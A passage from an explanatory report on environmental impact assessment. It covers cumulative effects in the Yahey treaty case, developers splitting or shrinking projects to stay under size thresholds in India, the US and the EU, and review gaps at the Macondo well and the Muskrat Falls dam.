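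A low score doesn't show that a wind farm did harm. Willsteed and colleagues based the scale on what marine managers need to know, and many developers can't find out that much about their neighbours. Weak assessment can also work against the developer. Concern about cumulative effects led to the refusal of one offshore wind application, possibly because the assessment was too cautious, and uncertainty about the method delayed some others by up to 42 months.

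### Which projects to count, and over what area

Adding up the effects correctly is not enough if the list of other projects or the boundary is wrong. Greek wind power illustrates both problems. Gallou, Xistrakis and Moustakas, in *Wind energy and protected areas on islands* (2026), mapped 3,831 projects across 871 islands. Of their 3,837 licensing records, 193 were for projects in operation, 3,011 for projects approved or at an intermediate stage, and 633 for projects rejected or terminated.

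An assessor who counts only operating wind farms leaves out a queue of proposed ones more than fifteen times as large. If she counts the whole queue, she will probably include many turbines that nobody will build. The 1978 American definition of cumulative effects covered "reasonably foreseeable" projects, but she can't tell from that phrase where in the queue to stop.

The choice of area matters just as much. Only 105 of the islands had any recorded project, and the projects were heavily concentrated even among those. A total for the whole archipelago could look modest even though a few islands held most of the development. Islands with more protected land tended to have less total area under wind projects, but the projects covered a larger share of the island. The researchers interpret this as developers crowding into the remaining unprotected land. Island size may explain part of the pattern,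 because a given wind farm takes up a larger share of a small island.

Gallou and colleagues measured the area inside project boundaries, which is larger than the area builders disturb, and did not examine the quality of any assessment. Their maps still show how much the answer depends on the denominator. A Canadian court had to choose between denominators in a case with much more at stake.

### Twenty thousand wells

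The Blueberry River First Nations are an Indigenous community in north-eastern British Columbia. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, and the Crown promised that they could keep hunting, trapping and fishing, except on land the government "took up" for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. Their claimed territory of about 38,000 square kilometres lies over a large gas field. In 2015 they sued the province, arguing that it had permitted so much industry that the promise had become meaningless.

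In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Blueberry River First Nations claimed that the combined effects of many projects had infringed their rights under Treaty 8. After more than 160 days of trial, Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for them. She found that the province had breached the treaty by allowing extensive development over many years without assessing its cumulative impact or ensuring that the community could still exercise its rights. *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) reports that no court had previously held that the cumulative effects of multiple projects could infringe a treaty.

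By January 2016 the claimed territory had 19,974 oil and gas wells, about a third of them active. The well sites covered 10,482 hectares, only 0.3 percent of the territory. Loggers had cut another 195,091 hectares since 1950, or about 5 percent. Yet in a 2016 atlas, 73 percent of the territory was within 250 metres of some industrial disturbance and 84 percent was within 500 metres. In data from 2018, the figures were 85 and 91 percent. Woodward and Company's *Blueberry River First Nations Proves Province Breached Treaty No. 8* describes the difference as an increase in disturbance, though some of it may come from the change of dataset.

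The 0.3 percent and the 85 percent are both correct, but they measure different things. A well site is small, but it needs a road and usually a pipeline, and their effects reach into the forest on either side. An expert witness explained that dust may settle on berries 30 metres away and noise may carry 50 metres, while predators that travel along a cleared line can get much deeper into the forest.

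The province objected that land within 250 metres of a road is not necessarily spoiled, and that the effect fades with distance. Both points are true, so the 85 percent is not the share of land destroyed. However, the judge noted that the province's own caribou plan used a distance of 500 metres. The province also objected to counting wells that companies had restored, but photographs of one restored well showed something like a field where there had been forest.

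The two sides also disagreed about logging. The province said that companies had harvested only 11 percent of the core of the territory in 40 years, or about 200,000 of 1.8 million hectares. But the 1.8 million hectares included lakes, rivers, wetlands and mountain tops, which can't be logged. Blueberry's lawyers took the most heavily logged district and counted only harvestable land. By their estimate, companies had cut 110,000 of its 280,000 hectares, or 39 percent. Adding the 50,000 hectares they assumed had gone to oil and gas raised the share to 57 percent. They had changed the area as well as the type of land, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the province's. The judge called 11 percent a gross underestimate and put the share of land logged or otherwise developed at between 50 and 75 percent.

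The officials who had permitted all this each saw only part of it. An official in the energy ministry testified that selling drilling rights was "purely subsurface-related" and did not affect treaty rights, because a company needed a separate permit before it could disturb the land. The commission that issued those permits took the sale of drilling rights to mean that the government considered the area suitable for development. The judge concluded that each agency could believe the other was dealing with the treaty.

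Even the courts had trouble dealing with cumulative effects while the case was under way. *Tipping Points* (Smith and Jones, 2021), an account from an environmental law group that welcomed the trial ruling, describes how Blueberry asked a judge in 2015 to stop the auction of several timber licences. He refused, partly because dealing with the dispute project by project would not serve the public interest. Blueberry then asked the court to halt a much broader range of development, but in 2017 the court found that this would be too disruptive and that the balance of convenience favoured the province. Permitting therefore continued until the trial ended.

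*Yahey* is strong evidence that a long series of separate approvals can have a combined effect that a court finds unlawful. It is weaker evidence about environmental impact assessment itself, because the case concerned the whole system of permits, drilling rights and logging plans, and the judge was applying a treaty rather than an ecological limit. It also cannot show how common such outcomes are, since few communities have a treaty to enforce or can sustain a case for six years.

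### Whether regional assessment does better

Duinker and Greig wanted governments to take over most of the work and assess a whole watershed or ecological region at once. A government can require companies to share their plans, and it can pay for research on thresholds that takes longer than any one project's review. It can also compare different patterns of development before approving any. In the river example, it would know about the 90 units, the limit and all six applications. Large projects would still need their own assessments, which could draw on the regional one, and companies would share the cost.

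The province and several First Nations ran a joint regional assessment that supplied much of the total in *Yahey*. It mapped disturbance across north-eastern British Columbia and compared the remaining old forest with what natural conditions would have produced. In the district at the centre of Blueberry's territory, forest older than 140 years made up 9 percent, compared with the 17 to 33 percent researchers would have expected. They found no forest older than 250 years, compared with an expected 6 to 12 percent. Because the assessment used natural conditions as the baseline, it included losses from earlier decades.

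But they finished the old-forest report in June 2019, after the trial had begun, and knowing the total did not oblige anyone to act on it. Smith and Jones quote the judge's finding that the province's Cumulative Effects Framework set no limits that would require officials to act, and that officials admitted they could not refuse a permit on the grounds of its impact on treaty rights. When the forests ministry asked logging companies to move some of their cutting out of the crowded core, the companies did not comply, saying that they already met the requirements and would move as opportunities in the core declined.

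Experience elsewhere is similar, though little of it is documented. Duinker and Greig cite a regional framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine, a sensitive area in southern Ontario. The authorities never used it to manage cumulative effects, and Duinker and Greig knew of no other comprehensive framework that had got further. Willsteed and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that regional assessors tend to use better methods than project assessors but have less influence on decisions. They add that both groups face many of the same difficulties, including disagreement about what a cumulative effect is.

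Regional assessment seems clearly better at measuring total effects, but there is little sign that it has limited them where nobody had to follow it. These few cases don't show what would happen if a regional assessment came with a binding limit.

Justice Burke's order went some way towards requiring one. She barred the province from authorising further activities that would breach the treaty, but delayed the ban by six months, and told the two sides to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative impacts. By March 2023 the province had reached agreements with Blueberry and other First Nations. According to the title of a Mondaq article about the aftermath of the Supreme Court of British Columbia decision, the agreements reopened land to development while minimising new disturbance.

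Even small new disturbances add to the total unless old sites recover faster than companies open new ones, and recovery is slow. The Supreme Court of British Columbia judgment cites a draft provincial caribou plan that counts a line cleared through upland forest as restored only after more than 35 years, and one through lowland forest only after at least a century.

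## How developers respond to size thresholds

Size thresholds in screening can increase the number of small projects, because they give developers a reason to keep each project small. Size is less open to interpretation than significance, because a quarry either covers more than 25 hectares or it doesn't. But the developer chooses the quarry's size and knows the threshold before drawing up the plans.

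### Why projects gather below a line

Suppose limestone earns a landowner €100,000 a hectare, and an assessment costs €300,000 in fees and delay. Quarries of up to 25 hectares need no assessment. Each owner has a deposit of a fixed size and can dig all or part of it.

| Size of deposit | Profit from digging all of it | Profit from stopping at 25 hectares | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hectares | €2.4 million (no assessment) | not applicable | dig all 24 |
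| 26 hectares | €2.3 million | €2.5 million | stop at 25 |
| 27 hectares | €2.4 million | €2.5 million | stop at 25 |
| 28 hectares | €2.5 million | €2.5 million | no difference |
| 30 hectares | €2.7 million | €2.5 million | dig all 30 |

The owner of a 26-hectare deposit can avoid a €300,000 assessment by quarrying only 25 hectares, giving up one hectare worth €100,000. At 28 hectares the two choices are equally profitable, and above that it is more profitable to quarry the whole deposit and commission the assessment. Quarries that would have covered between 25 and 28 hectares therefore all end up at 25, an effect economists call bunching. A chart of quarry sizes would show a peak at 25 hectares, a gap up to 28, and ordinary numbers of quarries from there upwards.

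The width of the gap, here 3 hectares, is the cost of crossing the threshold divided by the profit per hectare. Researchers can also work backwards from the gap to estimate what the rule costs. Real gaps are less clear because profits vary and some owners would have needed an assessment for other reasons.

An owner can also get below the threshold by dividing the project. A single 50-hectare quarry earns €5 million less €300,000 for the assessment. Two neighbouring 25-hectare quarries, each with its own application, earn €5 million less the cost of a second application and a second gate. If those cost €100,000, the owner gains €200,000 by splitting. Shrinking is worthwhile only for projects up to three hectares over the threshold, but splitting can be worthwhile for much larger ones, as long as the extra applications and gates cost less than the assessment.

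An owner who shrinks a planned quarry from 27 hectares to 25 leaves two hectares of hillside untouched, which may be exactly what the rule was meant to achieve. Splitting a 50-hectare quarry into smaller projects spares none of the hillside, and all 50 hectares go unassessed. Both responses add to the same peak on a chart of quarry sizes, but the number of projects can help distinguish them. Shrinking moves one project from above the threshold to below it, while splitting removes one from above and adds two or more below.

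### Mining leases in India

Since 1994 Indian mines larger than 5 hectares had needed environmental clearance, an approval based on an EIA. Smaller mines needed none. In 2006 the government kept the 5-hectare threshold but made clearance more demanding and more expensive. Developers had to apply for terms of reference for each mine, new expert committees reviewed the applications, and mines between 5 and 25 hectares needed a public hearing, previously required only above 25 hectares.

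*Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants* (Balietti, Page and colleagues, 2018) studies Indian mining leases from 2000 to 2013. After the reform, the average mine became smaller, and leases bunched just below 5 hectares. Districts with a higher proportion of these small mines lost significantly more forest per hectare of leased land.

Two members of that team, Pande and Sudarshan, published yearly counts in a separate evaluation, *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process* (2019). Between 2006 and 2007, the number of new leases between 5 and 15 hectares fell by 73, while the number at 5 hectares or below rose by 242. Pande and Sudarshan note that this would be consistent with owners splitting mines of around 15 hectares into three. If all 73 missing mines had been that large, splitting would account for 219 of the 242 extra leases. If they had typically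 been nearer 10 hectares and been split into two, splitting would account for only 146, and the rest would be small mines that opened for other reasons.

Either way, shrinking alone cannot explain the numbers, because it would have added only 73. Pande and Sudarshan treat the counts as descriptive evidence, and a general boom in small-scale mining could have contributed, but it would not explain why mines of the next size up became rarer in the same year. They saw no change among mines above 15 hectares. This also makes sense if splitting is the main response, since a 25-hectare mine would need at least five leases to stay within the size limit.

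The forest result is harder to interpret. Small mines may do more damage per hectare because each needs its own road and clearing, or because nobody attached conditions to them. The districts may also have differed in other ways, such as how strictly officials enforced the law. The same reform handed many decisions to the states. Lovo's *The effect of environmental decentralization on polluting industries in India*, which used data on firms from 1998 to 2012, found that after the reform more new firms in the affected polluting industries started up in states with weaker enforcement.

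If the small mines themselves cause the higher loss per hectare, the exemption both let some harm go unassessed and pushed mining towards a form that destroys more forest per hectare leased.

Balietti and colleagues found that mines that stayed above the line also reacted, by starting to clear forest earlier than similar mines had before 2006. Pande and Sudarshan, using satellite images, found that mines applying after the reform were 19 percentage points more likely to clear forest illegally before they had approval. They caution that this is a trend over time, not a measured effect of the reform. Their data also show how easily a chart of mine sizes can mislead. The slight bunching just below the old 25-hectare line for hearings before the reform faded once the line no longer mattered, as the theory predicts, but it amounted to only about two mines.

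### Factories near the 100-ton line

The other statistical study concerns a permit rule, not an EIA rule. Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory or power plant counts as a "major source" if it could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year. The threshold is 25 tons in some areas with very bad air, and 10 in one Californian district. Major sources face tighter standards and more frequent permit renewals, and in polluted areas they have to buy offsets. The threshold doesn't determine whether anyone studies the plant's effects on its surroundings, but it creates the same incentive as an EIA threshold because costs jump when a plant crosses it.

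In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) collected permit records from the 1990s to the 2020s for 46,348 facilities in nine states, about half of them in Illinois. The work is preliminary and exists as slides from September 2025. No finished paper seems to have followed.

Facilities cluster just below each of the three thresholds. Ozaltun and colleagues fitted an economic model in which major sources pay a fixed cost and a higher price for each ton. In the fitted model, the smallest plant that chooses to be a major source could emit about 124 tons, so the model predicts no plants between 100 and 124 tons. Some real plants do fall in that range, which the researchers treat as noise. Inspectors and regulators also scrutinized plants above the threshold more, by about half a standard deviation on an index of inspections, violations and penalties.

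The law counts potential emissions, which engineers calculate from the plant's design, its pollution controls and any limits in its permit, such as a maximum number of operating hours a year. This figure can fall even when actual emissions don't. In 2019 ExxonMobil amended a permit for a chemical plant in Baton Rouge to remove emission sources for synthetic-rubber processes it had already shut down. The potential emissions on the permit went down, although the closed lines were already emitting nothing.

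The bunching could come from cleaner plants or only from lower numbers in their permits. Ozaltun and colleagues conclude that many large firms shrink to avoid the regulation, and they compare the permits with actual emissions from state inventories. Plants within 20 tons of the threshold on either side emitted, on average, about 18 to 22 percent of what their permits allowed.

If owners were only changing the paperwork, plants just below the line should emit an unusually large share of their potential. For example, a plant that could emit 120 tons and actually emits 24 is emitting 20 percent of its potential. If its owner gets the potential figure down to 99 tons and changes nothing else, the share rises to about 24 percent. If every plant just below the line had done this, the average share there would be about 24 percent, which is outside the observed range. If half of them had, it would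 be about 22 percent, which is at the edge of the range. The comparison is therefore good evidence that paperwork changes don't explain the whole cluster, but they could still explain a good deal of it.

Even a change on paper can have some value. A plant that accepts a legal limit on its operating hours gives up the right to run more later, though it may never have planned to. How much this is worth depends on whether the limit lasts. *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026) reports that since January 2026, a related rule for hazardous air pollutants has again allowed plants to move from the major class to one with less stringent standards. A plant could install filters to meet the strict standard, fall below the threshold as a result, change class, and then have less reason to keep the filters working well.

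### When several applications are one project

European officials and lawyers call splitting a project "salami-slicing". *Examining 'Salami-Slicing' in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ghirxi, 2023), a dissertation on Malta, describes four forms distinguished by the European Commission. A developer can build on two neighbouring plots and treat them as separate projects, divide the work between two related companies, start small and extend later, or break a large modification into small ones. In Qala, Malta, for instance, four applications from different people together made up a complex of 165 flats. Newspapers reported that all the applicants had links to the developer, whose advertising presented the flats as a single project. The first three applications received permits.

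Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, reviewed the literature, law and practice, mainly in Spain, and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. He also found that developers split projects in different ways and for different reasons, not only to avoid an EIA. His conclusion about how common splitting is seems plausible, but it isn't a rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many of a country's small projects are parts of larger ones, which is difficult because a successful split leaves little trace in the records.

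Court cases give some idea of how developers split projects. Ghirxi reproduces Enríquez de Salamanca's list of 24 rulings, five from the EU's Court of Justice and 19 from Spanish courts. All five EU rulings went against splitting. In one, Madrid had divided the rebuilding of its ring road into 15 projects, each under the threshold for an assessment. Another concerned a power line with 7.4 kilometres in Austria and 41 in Italy. The threshold was 15 kilometres, so the Austrian part seemed exempt, but the court held that Austria had to assess it because the line was one project.

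The court had already set out the principle in *Commission v Ireland* (1999), which Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025) reviews for the Irish planning regulator. Ireland had set thresholds by size alone for peat extraction, afforestation and land reclamation. The Commission argued that no peat project of the relevant kind had ever been assessed, although mechanisation had turned small-scale digging into an industry and the bogs kept disappearing. The court found that the thresholds ignored a project's nature and location, and that Ireland had failed to ensure that developers could not avoid them by splitting their projects.

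A government can make a threshold useless by setting it too high, even if developers do nothing to avoid it. In a Dutch case, the challengers argued that the minimum size for dyke works was so high that no river dyke reached it. The court ruled that a state cannot exempt a whole class of projects in this way unless all of them, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. It later applied the same reasoning to an Austrian rule that required an EIA for an airport expansion only if it would add 20,000 flights a year.

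The principle against splitting is clear enough, but the Spanish courts had trouble applying it. They rejected the complaint in about half of their 19 cases. Several cases were about wind farms. In one, all the groups of turbines shared a transformer station, so the judges treated them as a single wind farm. In others, each group had its own access road and power line, and the judges treated them as separate. A developer who reads these rulings might build an extra road and power line, which could do more harm than applying honestly for one large wind farm.

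Developers sometimes have a good reason to build in stages. A Spanish court accepted that the authorities had divided a motorway because of budgets and priorities, not to avoid an assessment. Spain's Supreme Court said that some works are too large or expensive to process all at once, and that the question is whether the division looks artificial. British courts ask whether the proposed project is an integral part of a larger development that is bound to follow, and they rarely find that it is. The law firm Brodies describes one exception, a bridge over a railway with no road at either end, meant to open up land for housing. The planning authority and the High Court both thought the bridge was a project in its own right, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

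Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022), in *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, propose a partial solution based on EU and Greek rulings. Certain signs would create a presumption that separate applications belong together, which the developer could try to rebut. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the plans. It still depends on someone noticing the signs and on a definition of a single project. If a low-impact clause limited each of an AI system's actions separately, its designer would similarly have to define where one action ends and the next begins.

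### Looking below the line

Countries have adopted various rules against splitting. These are some of the measures that Enríquez de Salamanca collected from a 2012 report:

| Way of splitting | Countermeasure | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring plots | Count projects together if they share a site or facilities | Germany |
| Related companies | Treat different developers as one | Sweden |
| Extensions and modifications over time | Count changes approved in the previous five years | Austria |
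| Any of these | Decide case by case whether a project needs an EIA | Denmark, Finland, Spain |

Ireland now combines a size threshold with a review of smaller projects. An EIA is compulsory for housing schemes of more than 500 homes and wind farms of more than five turbines. For smaller projects of a listed type, the planning authority carries out a preliminary examination of their nature, size or location. If there is no real likelihood of significant effects, the project needs no EIA. If the authority has significant and realistic doubt, it asks the developer for more information and makes a formal screening decision. If there is a real likelihood of significant effects, the developer has to write a full report.

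Such a review would help with the hypothetical 24-hectare quarry, because an official would at least have to consider where it is. It works less well when a developer splits a project, because each piece may do little harm by itself. The official would notice the split only by also looking at the application for the plot next door.

England exempts projects below certain size thresholds and sets lower thresholds near sensitive places, but it also has a "safety net" that lets officials call in a small project for examination. France has a safety net too, while Germany has lower thresholds near sensitive places but no safety net. Fieldfisher Ireland considers a safety net prudent wherever the law excludes small projects. It also warns that examining every project individually would take up officials' time on many that don't need it.

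Some safeguards create a new threshold that developers can stay below. Austria adds neighbouring projects together, but it exempts any project smaller than a quarter of the threshold from that check, much as the Netherlands exempted projects below its minimum value for nitrogen. Developers of a hotel and office complex in central Vienna, inside a World Heritage Site, relied on limits of this kind. Their site covered 1.55 hectares, and the threshold was 15 hectares. The EU court again objected to limits based only on size.

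Little is known about how well these measures work. The rulings show that courts will act against splitting when somebody notices it, can afford to sue and persuades a judge, but they provide little evidence about the splits that nobody challenged. Officials could screen every small project and still let nearly all of them through, so the existence of a review is not evidence that it catches much.

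The most relevant figures come from Denmark, where officials decide case by case whether a project needs an EIA. Ghirxi cites a study by Nielsen and colleagues of 98 screenings, mostly of livestock farms. In about 45 percent, the developer had changed the project before or during the process, for example by making it smaller, moving it or choosing different equipment. This suggests that screening can improve projects even when no EIA follows. But Bidstrup later surveyed 121 practitioners and found that developers commonly adjusted their proposals in informal talks to avoid the cost of an assessment, which he thought weakened the system.

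The two findings are easier to reconcile if one ignores the developer's motives. A farmer who plans for fewer pigs only to avoid paperwork still keeps fewer pigs, and the stream gets less manure. The problem arises if the farmer applies for the remaining pigs two years later. Nobody can tell these cases apart at screening, so researchers would have to return to the farms after several years and count the animals. Austria's rule of adding up five years of changes at least makes officials consider earlier expansions.

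A 2012 ruling by India's Supreme Court could provide a better test. The court ruled that mines below 5 hectares need clearance too, which removed the exemption that had made small leases attractive. If the exemption caused the splitting, lease sizes should have spread back above 5 hectares in the following years. The lease records in both Indian studies end in 2013, which is too early to show whether this happened.

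## Deepwater Horizon and Muskrat Falls: effects left outside the assessment

A size threshold exempts small projects one at a time, but American agencies can also exempt a whole class of actions if they conclude that such actions normally do no significant harm. Regulators used such an exemption to approve the oil well that blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010. In Labrador, the company behind the Muskrat Falls dam left an estuary out of its assessment by ending the study area at the mouth of the river.

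### Categorical exclusions

This exemption is the categorical exclusion, which the government also claimed for the golf course in Washington, D.C. Agencies typically use it for minor actions they repeat often, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). The federal railway administration, for example, excludes drilling test bores for soil samples. An official who applies an exclusion writes neither an EIS nor an environmental assessment, the shorter study agencies use to decide whether they need an EIS.

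*National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, cites a White House estimate that about 95 percent of analyses under the Act are exclusions and less than 1 percent are full EISs. The estimate is rough because agencies do not routinely count their exclusions. It also measures the share of reviews, not of environmental harm, and most of the excluded actions may well be harmless.

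Each exclusion has its own catch-all constraint. Before using an exclusion, an official normally checks for "extraordinary circumstances", meaning features of the site or the project that make significant harm more likely than usual. If the official finds any, the action may need a full review. This check is meant to cover cases that nobody thought of when the agency defined the class, but in practice officials work from a list, and its items often concern things that other laws already protect, such as endangered species and historic buildings.

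The test has also become easier to pass. In *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy*, Scarlett (2026), as chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), advised agencies that an extraordinary circumstance doesn't by itself rule out an exclusion. Where its own procedures allow, an agency can still use one if it decides that significant harm is unlikely or changes the project to avoid the harm. This is sensible when a project can't affect a protected wetland nearby, but it means that officials judge significance, which an assessment is supposed to determine, without doing the assessment.

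Under the same guidance, which isn't binding, an agency can justify a new exclusion by showing that its earlier assessments of similar projects predicted no significant effects. Scarlett suggests checking those predictions against later data where available, but doesn't require it. The prediction audits described earlier found that such data often don't exist. An agency can also borrow another agency's exclusion and keep using it after the first agency has dropped it, as long as the original reasoning remains valid.

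Congress can exclude projects from assessment by law without a finding that they are harmless. It created one such exclusion for oil and gas projects in 2005. Capone and Ruple, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that projects using this exclusion disturbed more land per well than projects that had been assessed.

### The Macondo well

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had studied oil spills several times before BP began drilling its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), published four months after the accident, is the fullest account of those studies.

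| Date | Review | Subject | Treatment of large spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Environmental assessment | Deepwater drilling in the Gulf | Controlling a blowout could take 60 to 120 days; more research needed |
| April 2007 | EIS | National five-year leasing program | Oil from deep water would degrade before reaching shore |
| April 2007 | EIS | Eleven lease sales in the Gulf | Same conclusion, with estimates of how likely spills were |
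| October 2007 | Environmental assessment | One of those sales | Nothing new to add |
| March and April 2009 | Exclusion reviews | BP's exploration plan | No new analysis |
| May 2009 to April 2010 | Exclusions | Four drilling permits | No new analysis |

Relying on earlier, broader documents in this way is called tiering, and CEQ's regulations encouraged it. It saves officials from describing the whole Gulf again for every well. The later documents are supposed to be more specific about the site, but the agency wrote less about a blowout as it came closer to approving an actual well.

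The environmental reviewers left out a spill as large as the one BP had projected. BP's exploration plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Staff in another part of MMS compared that figure with the company's claim that it could handle 300,000 barrels a day, but neither number appeared in the agency's environmental or decision documents. In the EIS for the lease sales, the larger of the two spill categories started at 10,000 barrels. At BP's worst-case rate, the well would release that much in about an hour and a half.

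MMS's 2000 assessment also estimated that a blowout might last 60 to 120 days. Multiplying BP's daily rate by that duration gives roughly 10 to 19 million barrels. The flow would probably have weakened over that time, so this total is too high as a forecast, but even a tenth of it would have been a catastrophe. The two estimates were in separate files, and the environmental reviewers never combined them.

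Part of the reason was that MMS based its conclusions on spills in US waters since 1964. In 1979 a Mexican well in the Gulf, Ixtoc I, had blown out and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. MMS discussed Ixtoc when it described how oil affects turtles and birds, but left it out of the probability calculation because the well was in Mexican waters. CEQ's 1986 rule, which replaced the duty to analyse the worst case, still covered improbable catastrophes if there was credible evidence for them, which Ixtoc seems to have provided.

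The American record of deepwater drilling was also short. By 1995 companies had started 901 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water without a major blowout. Even if one in 500 such wells had a major blowout on average, the chance of drilling 901 without one would be about one in six.

Approving wells one at a time made the risk look smaller still. In the EIS for the lease sales, MMS called spills above 1,000 barrels "low-probability events". In the same document it put the chance of at least one such spill in the central Gulf, over the 40-year life of the program, at 69 to 86 percent. A separate agency analysis two months later put it at 94 to 96 percent. There is no contradiction, because a risk that is tiny for one well can be close to certain for thousands. But an official who excludes a single well from review sees only the tiny risk, much as an assessor on the river sees only 2 units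 of pollution at a time. (Most spills of 1,000 barrels would be far smaller than the one that followed.)

The exclusions that MMS used for Macondo dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was common. By 1986 companies had drilled at least 330 deepwater wells in the Gulf, and by 2010 they had drilled 3,754. The exclusion for exploration plans had exceptions for "relatively untested deepwater" and "new or unusual technology". Macondo was under almost 5,000 feet of water, and members of the public later pointed to both exceptions in their comments to CEQ. The exclusion applied only in the central and western Gulf. A well in the eastern Gulf would probably have had closer scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*. The law also gave MMS no more than 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which left little time for a longer review.

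The check for extraordinary circumstances did not help either. The reviewers considered how normal drilling might affect marine sanctuaries, seabed features and shipwrecks, but they did not analyse a blowout because their colleagues had already covered spills at the lease-sale stage. The catch-all check therefore missed a known, listed effect that the agency had described in some detail nine years earlier.

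MMS approved the last drilling permit on 15 April 2010, the day BP applied for it. Five days later the well blew out and the rig exploded, killing 11 people and starting what the Congressional Research Service calls the worst oil spill in American history.

A longer environmental review would probably not have prevented the blowout, which depended on engineering inside the well, but it might have reduced the damage. In 2000 MMS was already concerned that few rigs could drill a relief well at such depths, and it proposed evaluating measures to prevent and contain spills. Those measures did not appear in any of the later documents. Officials may not have acted on a fuller report, since the plan they approved included BP's worst-case figure. Because of the lawsuits, CEQ did not judge whether the reviews were adequate, so its report is good evidence of where the information was lost but does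 not indicate that anyone broke the law.

After the spill, the agency required companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios with their plans, and the Department of the Interior restricted the use of offshore exclusions while it re-examined them. But the exclusions remained, and as of 2024 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), one of the successors to MMS, still described them as established in the 1980s.

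### Muskrat Falls and the estuary

Muskrat Falls is a hydroelectric dam on the lower Churchill River in Labrador. When a reservoir floods soil, microbes turn some of the mercury there into methylmercury, a nerve poison that builds up in fish and in the animals and people that eat them. Nalcor Energy, the provincial company developing the dam, expected methylmercury levels to rise in the reservoir and the river, and its assessment covered both.

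The study area ended at the river's mouth. Beyond it are Goose Bay and Lake Melville, an estuary where Inuit communities fish and hunt seals, and which lies partly within the Labrador Inuit land claim. The company justified this boundary by citing dilution, arguing from 2009 on that there was no reasonable possibility of an effect farther out. Nalcor Energy (2015) later told the public that, in its modelling, concentrations fell rapidly in Goose Bay and reached background levels within Lake Melville.

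The company's prediction of no effect in the estuary was a reasonable hypothesis, but the company used it to leave the estuary out of the assessment. The assessment therefore did not have to examine the prediction, which made it hard to test. An earlier dam upstream, at Churchill Falls, also gave reason to doubt it. After that dam, methylmercury in fish had peaked at more than ten times its previous level. The effects were detected more than 300 kilometres downstream and lasted over 30 years.

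The Inuit raised the problem during the dam's design and permitting, and scientists later proposed a mechanism. Fresh river water is lighter than seawater, so it can spread over an estuary as a brackish surface layer instead of mixing all the way down. Fisheries and Oceans Canada reviewed 2015 work by Schartup and colleagues on how methylmercury becomes enriched in northern estuaries. The department reasoned that if the proposed mechanism was right, the increase in methylmercury would probably extend as far as the brackish layer in the upper estuary. University researchers then modelled the dam's effects and projected that methylmercury would peak at about 10 times its earlier level in the river and 2.6 times in the estuary's surface water.

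The monitoring covered a wider area than the assessment had. The developer's plan for testing its predictions includes Goose Bay and Lake Melville (Newfoundland & Labrador Hydro, 2024). Nalcor also had its forecasts redone with field data, this time for the estuary as well (Reed Harris Environmental, *Updated analysis of predicted increases in methylmercury concentrations and downstream export*, 2018). The plant has been running since November 2021.

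So far the predicted rise has not appeared in the fish. *Supplemental Human Health Risk Assessment (HHRA)* (Willis, 2025), a consultant's memo on the dam operator's website, gives these concentrations in milligrams of mercury per kilogram, each an upper estimate of the average.

| | Baseline, 2010–2016 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brook trout | 0.07 | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
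| Rainbow smelt | 0.12 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.035 |
| Seal pups, meat | 0.08 | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.086 | 0.12 |
| Seal pups, liver | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Canada's limit for mercury in most fish is 0.5, far above any of the fish figures. Mercury in fish does not track mercury in water exactly, but if levels in trout had risen in proportion to the projection for the estuary's surface, they would have reached about 0.18. In 2024 they were less than half their baseline. Nalcor itself had expected a rise in the reservoir and the river, but Willis reports no significant sustained increase in fish from any of the affected waters. However, his table combines fish caught from the reservoir to outer Lake Melville into one figure per species, so a rise in one place might not show.

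The results for seal pups are less reassuring. Mercury in their meat almost quadrupled between 2021 and 2024, from an unusually low start, and ended 50 percent above the baseline. Willis thinks the dam is probably not the cause, because seals vary a lot, they may feed elsewhere, and the fish they eat have not changed much. He also says mercury takes years or even decades to show up in top predators. The evidence from the fish is fairly strong. But the delay also weakens the good news, because if seals respond that slowly, three years of operation can't show that the dam will leave them unaffected.

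Willis puts the risk to people's health at low to negligible. He also notes that monitoring has continued past the period in which the developer's consultants predicted a peak. According to WSP Canada's *2024 Muskrat Falls Environmental Effects Monitoring* (2025), annual mercury sampling is to continue until concentrations have peaked and declined. On the evidence up to 2024, Nalcor's forecast for the estuary looks more accurate than its critics'. That doesn't justify the boundary, because in 2009 the company had not done the work needed to support that forecast.

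### A chain of documents and a line on a map

Anyone who compared the Muskrat Falls study area with the places where Inuit families hunt could see that it left out the lake, and people objected before the company flooded the reservoir. Their objections could not change the original boundary, but the forecasts and sampling eventually extended beyond it.

The omission at Macondo was much harder to notice because MMS had studied oil spills. To find the gap, a reader would have had to follow the references back through four earlier documents and compare them with a number in BP's plan. Each official could assume that somebody else had dealt with blowouts. Later documents repeated the earlier conclusions ("very low-probability", "minimal") but mostly left out the doubts and requests for research from 2000. CEQ's main recommendation was therefore that later reviews carry forward the underlying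 data and retest the old assumptions.

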